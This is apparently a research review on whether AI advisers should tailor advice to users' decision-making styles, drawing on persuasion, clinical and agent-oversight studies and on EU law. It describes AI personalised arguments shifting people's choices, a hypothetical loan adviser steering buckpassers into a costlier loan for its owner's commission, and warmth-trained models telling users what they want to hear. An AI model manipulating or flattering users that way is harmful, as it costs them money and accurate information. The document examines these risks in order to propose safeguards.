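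Participants who got personalised arguments noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced. Those whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards the AI's ranking, but were less inclined to think it was right. Part of that extra movement was unavoidable, because anyone who already agreed with the AI had no room to move closer.

The experiment provides only limited evidence that personalisation makes an AI more persuasive. Even with neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% of people changed their ranking after talking to the AI. Personalised arguments also didn't increase the shift in how likely people said they were to invest in the AI's preferred company. The tailoring may have mattered most to people who were nearly undecided between companies. Nobody risked any money, and there was no correct ranking, so moving towards the AI's view was not a mistake.

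The comparison between manner and arguments was also uneven, because participants noticed the personalised arguments much more than the matched manner. A stronger imitation of someone's way of speaking, or one kept up over weeks of conversation, might have had more effect.

Rahman and colleagues tested personality and personal circumstances, not decision-making style, so their results can't show whether buckpassers are easier to persuade than other people. The results show that tailoring can change decisions without changing satisfaction, which should concern designers who would give users different reasons depending on their style.

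### A profile of who can be steered

Suppose the loan adviser's owner earns a commission on Loan A, which costs nearly $1,200 more than Loan B. The owner could use buckpassing scores to identify borrowers who might accept Loan A without comparing the costs, give those borrowers a short recommendation, and say the design matches their style.

A questionnaire score might not help the owner much, because style only weakly predicts how people use AI advice. Observed behaviour could be a better guide. In the alien-medicine experiments, two deliberately wrong recommendations were enough to identify most of the people who tended to accept bad advice. A system could use that test to protect these people or to target them with misleading advice.

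Banning the profile would also prevent its protective use. A narrower safeguard would let the adviser use the profile for support but not for sales. Rahman and colleagues propose that an adviser show which outcome it is arguing for, whose interests that outcome serves and which personal facts changed its argument. The loan adviser could say that its owner earns more from Loan A and that it has emphasised low monthly payments because of the borrower's income.

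Some users won't know that they have a profile, because a system can infer their habits from clicks and reading times without giving them a questionnaire. Asking for consent addresses this if the request explains the profile's purpose. A borrower, for example, may agree to a style test if the results are used to make explanations clearer, but not if they are used for targeted selling.

Consent and disclosure don't necessarily stop persuasion. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed the tailoring and still moved towards the AI's ranking. The researchers also cite an experiment in which AI-personalised messages remained persuasive after people learned how the messages were made. The researchers therefore recommend letting users remove personal facts and see an unpersonalised version alongside the personalised one.

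Visible settings could make a psychological profile unnecessary. A borrower could choose between "give me a recommendation" and "help me compare", and switch at any time. Since people may choose what is comfortable instead of what helps, every mode should show the most important facts, such as the total cost of the loan.

Matching can also give some groups less information. In the food-myth experiment, younger people and those who rated their knowledge lower tended to score higher on buckpassing. If an adviser gave buckpassers shorter explanations, these groups would receive less detail on average, even though some of them might need it most.

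Offsetting raises a different question of fairness, because cognitive forcing may help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. A design that reduces errors overall could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. If both groups benefit, the wider gap isn't a sufficient reason to withhold the design, but it is a reason to check each group's results and consider aids that reduce effort.

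All these safeguards need an audit of what people decide. Suppose, in an example with invented figures, that the adviser's owner randomly gives some buckpassers the standard screen and the rest the tailored one, and that Loan B is right for all of them.

| | Standard screen | Tailored screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Chose Loan A | 20% | 30% |

The tailored screen is slightly more popular, but it leads one more buckpasser in ten to pay nearly $1,200 too much. A satisfaction survey would therefore support keeping the screen, even though an audit of decisions would show that it should be removed, whether or not anyone intended to steer borrowers. When no choice is objectively right, as with the drug companies, auditors can still measure whether tailoring moves people towards the option that benefits the adviser's owner.

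### What European Union law covers

European Union law has no specific rule on tailoring to decision-making style, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act restrict some of these practices.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Use of personal data, including profiling | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation and deception | 2 February 2025 |
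| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses listed in Annex III | Human oversight of high-risk AI, including awareness of automation bias | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as preferences or behaviour. Software that scores an identifiable user's decision-making style would normally fit this definition. An organisation that profiles users this way needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell them how it uses their data.

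The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation as already in force. The ban on manipulation covers techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, so an owner whose tailored screen misled buckpassers couldn't rely on good intentions as a complete defence.

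It is less clear whether the loan adviser would break this rule. The same analysis describes the ban as aimed at manipulation that people don't notice, but Rahman and colleagues' participants did notice the tailoring. A regulator would also have to decide whether losing $1,200 was significant harm.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is narrower. According to EPR's summary, it covers those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A tendency to leave decisions to others isn't on that list, so targeting buckpassers would come under the ban only if it also exploited a listed vulnerability, for example by singling out borrowers in severe poverty.

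Article 14 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the two new dates.

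The high-risk uses in Annex III include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 would therefore cover a bank employee overseeing an AI that assesses applicants' creditworthiness. It probably wouldn't cover a borrower using an AI only to compare two offers.

Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could warn the bank employee about automation bias and still supply a screen that makes accepting the AI's recommendation much easier than checking it.

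## Do the findings carry over to professionals and to current AI systems?

Most of the experiments described so far tested volunteers on short tasks, often with an AI that was wrong on a quarter to a half of the cases. A doctor who reads X-rays every day knows far more about the task, answers for mistakes and may use the same system for years. These differences could make decision-making style matter more or less. Medicine is the best field for checking this, because researchers have tested AI advice on thousands of clinicians.

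### What researchers have measured in clinicians

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies in which health professionals used AI advice. Each study had at least 30 participants and tested whether some factor changed clinicians' attitudes to the AI, use of its advice or performance. The most common factor was expertise (34 studies), followed by explanations (19), whether the AI was right (13) and existing attitudes to AI (11). The review does not report decision-making style as a factor.

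The table counts studies by what they found about experts, compared with less expert clinicians.

| Outcome | Lower for experts | No clear difference | Higher for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement with the AI's help | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Trust in the AI, or belief that it helps | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Following its advice | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Experts tend to trust the AI less, but expertise doesn't reliably predict who will do better with it. An expert who ignores the AI avoids its mistakes but also misses its corrections, so the result depends on whether the expert or the AI is more accurate. Existing attitudes predicted behaviour more consistently. By the review's count, they influenced whether clinicians accepted advice in 10 of 11 studies, but none of the 11 tested whether attitudes affected performance. Research on buckpassers similarly shows who will consult the AI, but not who will decide better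 with it.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) ran the closest clinical test of a style-like trait, Need for Cognition, in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about five of them. Need for Cognition predicted neither trust in the AI nor how far dermatologists moved towards its advice. Experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, and those who generally trust technology relied on it more.

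The dermatologists barely used the AI's advice, so their traits had little chance to affect how they used it. They corrected a wrong initial answer only 10% of the time when the AI was right, and kept a right one 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. The 10% figure exaggerates their failure to correct mistakes, because someone who moved most of the way towards the right answer could still be scored as wrong. Even so, their main problem was underreliance, which the screens that researchers propose for buckpassers would not address.

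The nearest health research on decision-making style concerns the public. Pinho, Leal and Miguel (2026), in *Profiling Decision-Making Styles Under Healthcare Resource Scarcity*, gave 3,084 adults in Portugal a shortened General Decision-Making Style questionnaire and asked them which of two patients should have priority in 20 scenarios. They found three profiles, including an analytical one that favoured the patient with more health to gain. They suggest that decision-support systems might adapt to such profiles, but no participant used a decision aid. With only two questions per style, the scales had reliabilities of 0.62 to 0.69, so a median split would put about a fifth of people in the wrong group.

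### How much AI help varied among 140 radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. For each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this with a reference probability:

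effect of AI = error without AI − error with AI

If the reference was 80 and a radiologist said 60 alone and 70 with the AI, the error fell from 20 to 10, an effect of +10.

Averaged over all the findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points. Their average errors without AI ranged from 6 to 14 points. For the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from −8.9 to +5.6. After adjusting for the part of this spread that is due to chance, Yu and colleagues found that the half of radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

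The researchers could not tell from experience which half a radiologist belonged in. They used years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and experience with AI tools to predict how much each radiologist would benefit. The group predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, compared with 0.09 for the group predicted to benefit less.

Skill was no better at predicting which radiologists would benefit from AI. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on separate cases, the link between them was not significant. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more from the AI. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases has probably had some bad luck, and will tend to do better on the next attempt with or without AI. A team that gives a new screen to the users with the worst records could similarly credit the screen with improvement that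 would have happened anyway.

Yu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance needs an individual approach, but their averages suggest the gain would be modest. Giving the AI to everyone improved the average by about 0.06 points, and giving it only to the half it helped would have improved it by about 0.24. The gap is larger for common findings, but nobody yet has a test to identify in advance whom the AI will help.

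The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by nearly 17. Misses this large were rare, but preventing them would help radiologists of every style. The researchers name decision-making processes as a predictor to study in future. Until someone finds a good predictor, they suggest testing each radiologist with the AI on representative cases. This is closer to adapting to users' behaviour than to sorting users by questionnaire.

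### Types of clinician, or responses to a case?

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023) describes how 24 intensive-care clinicians used AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each clinician chose treatments for four patients while thinking aloud. For three of them, an AI trained on hospital records recommended doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers picked cases where the AI's advice differed from common practice, then sorted the clinicians into four groups.

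| Group | Clinicians | What they did | Decisions the AI did not influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took parts of the advice, such as the drug but not the dose | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Took all of it when unsure and none when sure | 6 of 9 |
| Trust | 2 | Always took at least part of it | 0 of 6 |

Three decisions per clinician are too few to establish that the groups are types of person, although they resemble the executives' archetypes. The AI had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions, or 62.5%. If every clinician had the same 62.5% chance of ignoring it each time, about six of the 24 (0.625³, or 24%) would ignore it all three times by chance, and seven did. The results therefore fit a group of similar clinicians responding to different cases about as well as they fit four types.

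The clinicians' remarks support both readings. One clinician followed the AI on a patient they felt "ambivalent" about and dismissed its advice on another. Members of the Negotiate group often considered how sick the patient was before deciding how much to reconsider. But the researchers noticed that clinicians' general level of trust rarely changed with the kind of patient. Seniority didn't explain which group a clinician fell into, since both clinicians in the Trust group held the most senior rank.

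*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier study had lumped several behaviours together for each participant. In the new study, 25 physicians in specialist training treated four sepsis patients, and the researchers coded each thought separately. They also divided the AI's output into "cues", such as a risk score, an unusual feature of the case or the treatment other doctors had chosen.

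The same cue had different effects in different cases. All six physicians who saw a direct recommendation for a patient called Richard accepted it, because it fitted what most of them already thought. Many rejected advice to withhold both fluids and vasopressors from two other patients. Just mentioning an option could also change a decision. Of the 19 physicians who saw a mention of drugs to remove excess fluid from Richard, 12 considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI.

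Physicians also disagreed about which cues were useful. One welcomed predictions of death because they considered it the most important outcome, while another thought more about how to get patients off vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues relate such differences to specialty and the stage of treatment. They didn't measure decision-making style, so it could also have contributed.

Interviews with clinicians show similar variety. Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 qualitative studies and found that clinicians often used the same tool differently, with some starting from its prediction and others deciding first and using the prediction as a check. The studies attribute these differences to clinicians' understanding of AI, their expertise and the patients they had seen recently.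 A doctor whose last similar patient did badly may be wary of advice they would have accepted a month earlier, and a style questionnaire wouldn't detect the change.

### Style and its rivals

A hospital already knows a doctor's specialty and seniority, and what kind of decision the doctor is making, so a style questionnaire is worthwhile only if it adds to this information.

Expertise can greatly reduce the errors that wrong AI advice causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice also misled experienced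 doctors less than medical students. Still, even the very experienced radiologists became much less accurate, so every group needed protection from bad advice. This supports making the interface safer for everyone more than it supports building a separate one for beginners.

The type of decision also matters. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* randomly assigned physicians to a scenario about either prescribing a drug or referring a patient. Those given the prescribing scenario trusted the AI's consistency less and expected to rely more on their own examination. The differences were modest and came from an exploratory analysis, but because the scenarios were randomly assigned, the type of decision probably caused them.

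Time pressure can change how much anyone relies on AI. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made clinicians less accurate on their own, but relying on the AI made them as accurate as colleagues without a time limit. Workflow can also prevent clinicians from using AI at all. Clinicians in several of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed had no time for the AI's extra features, and *Aligning incentives*, an article on AI adoption, warns that hospitals often add AI to record screens that are already crowded. A detailed screen designed for vigilant doctors would not help them on a ward where nobody has time to read it.

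Küper and colleagues note that physicians must make the final decision for legal and ethical reasons, and this responsibility may narrow the differences between styles. A doctor who lets a friend choose their phone contract may be unwilling to let software choose a diagnosis. The same responsibility could make another doctor afraid to overrule the AI. No clinical study covered here tests either possibility, or whether style matters beyond expertise, task and time pressure. Current evidence supports designing around those three factors much more strongly than designing around style.

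### What a simulated AI leaves out

Twelve of the 45 studies in the medical review used simulated AI, with advice written by the researchers. This guarantees enough errors to study, but it can distort how people respond. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, an error rate that few hospitals would accept in a real tool.

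Which cases the AI gets wrong matters as much as how many. Küper and colleagues chose at random which lesions the AI would misjudge, regardless of difficulty. A real system may fail on the same hard cases as the doctor, where even careful checking won't reveal the mistake. It may also fail on cases that any attentive doctor would get right, where a vigilant decision-making style could prevent the error. An experiment with random errors can therefore overstate or understate the value of vigilance.

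Results also vary widely between groups of professionals. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, whereas the dermatologists usually kept their own correct answers.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how decisions changed over time. With practice, doctors might learn when to doubt a system, which would make their initial decision-making style less important. But *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that doctors, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so experience with a tool may not be enough to teach them when to doubt it.

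### Why a hospital might want one screen

Hospital teams often make decisions together. Sivaraman and colleagues followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, where four to ten people typically discussed each patient before a senior clinician approved the plan. If a tailored tool shows the night doctor a one-line recommendation and the day doctor a full comparison with a warning about the patient's kidneys, the day doctor can't assume at handover that the night doctor saw the warning.

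Separate screens also complicate training, since a colleague who helps a new doctor may never have used the same version. After an accident, investigators would have to find out which version the doctor saw and why it showed less information than others. Each version also needs testing, and testing four as thoroughly as a single version could require about four times as many participants. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites US guidance that treats systems recommending treatment as medical devices, and some clinicians in the study wanted a randomised trial before they would trust such a system.

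A defender of tailoring could answer most of these objections. Every version could contain the same facts and warnings and differ only in what appears first. The system could record each screen for auditors and offer a common view for rounds and handovers. Parsons and colleagues also found that clinicians have asked for displays that users can adjust to avoid overload, and for alert thresholds that suit local practice.

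Those requests support adjustable settings rather than a psychological test. Staff might also object to a test, since a high buckpassing score in an employer's files could come up later in a promotion decision or a lawsuit. Some complaints can be resolved with one change for all users. For example, when clinicians found a delirium tool's percentages hard to interpret, the developers replaced them with three risk levels.

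### Chat assistants and rarer errors

Many chat assistants now let users choose a conversational style, such as brief or friendly, and can remember facts about their lives, so some tailoring happens without a questionnaire. This tailoring may affect accuracy as well as tone. *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the experiment in which arguments built on personal facts changed investors' rankings, cites research showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

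The most relevant evidence on NFC from 2026 comes from *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which tested whether feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking would reduce how often they let a language model answer for them. After the researchers accounted for the type of feedback and the question, differences between people made up 82% of the remaining variation in this habit in their statistical model. People with higher NFC or more confidence let the language model answer less often and did better unaided. But neither trait detectably changed how well the feedback worked, so the study gives no reason to offer it to only one group.

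Other work suggests that factors besides decision-making style affect reliance on AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students' understanding of AI determined how they relied on it, while their expectations of success and the value they placed on the task determined how much. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) warns that even cautious users may scrutinize an answer less when it is fluent and the only one given.

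More accurate models also leave less accuracy to gain from tailoring. Suppose buckpassers accept wrong advice 10 percentage points more often than other users. This lowers their accuracy by 3 points if the AI is wrong on 30% of cases, as in the mammogram experiment, but by only 0.1 points if it is wrong on 1%. Rare errors also make it harder to learn from behaviour how a user responds to wrong advice. Observing responses to two wrong recommendations takes about seven cases at a 30% error rate and about 200 at 1%. Behavioural data would then be a less practical alternative to a questionnaire, but the questionnaire would still be a weak predictor.

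### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, and may ask for permission along the way. Small differences between users could matter more here, because one missed error can spoil the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of a harmful mistake. One user catches 60% of the mistakes and another catches 40%. The chance that at least one gets through is:

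- first user: 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.4)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%
- second user: 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.6)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

On any single step the two users differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but over the whole task they differ by about 8.

It is unknown whether decision-making style produces such differences. None of the 2026 studies of agents discussed here compares users by style, so there is no direct evidence that style matters more or less with agents than with ordinary advice.

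Decision-making style could matter at many points in the oversight of AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of oversight among software developers: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A vigilant person might do all four, while a buckpasser might only review the result. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), proper approval also requires users to remember the agent's plan and earlier actions, which current interfaces aren't designed to help them do. If so, even vigilant users may fail, and a better interface would help everyone.

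The situation affects oversight. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners watched agents more or less closely depending on the task and its risks. One often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish, and another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Questionnaires may be especially unreliable for this kind of work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which includes an experiment with 36 people using a coding agent, distinguishes feeling vigilant from being vigilant and reports that people's oversight often lapses without their noticing. Someone could truthfully say they usually check everything and still approve a harmful step. A designer would have to observe what users catch to find out who needs help.
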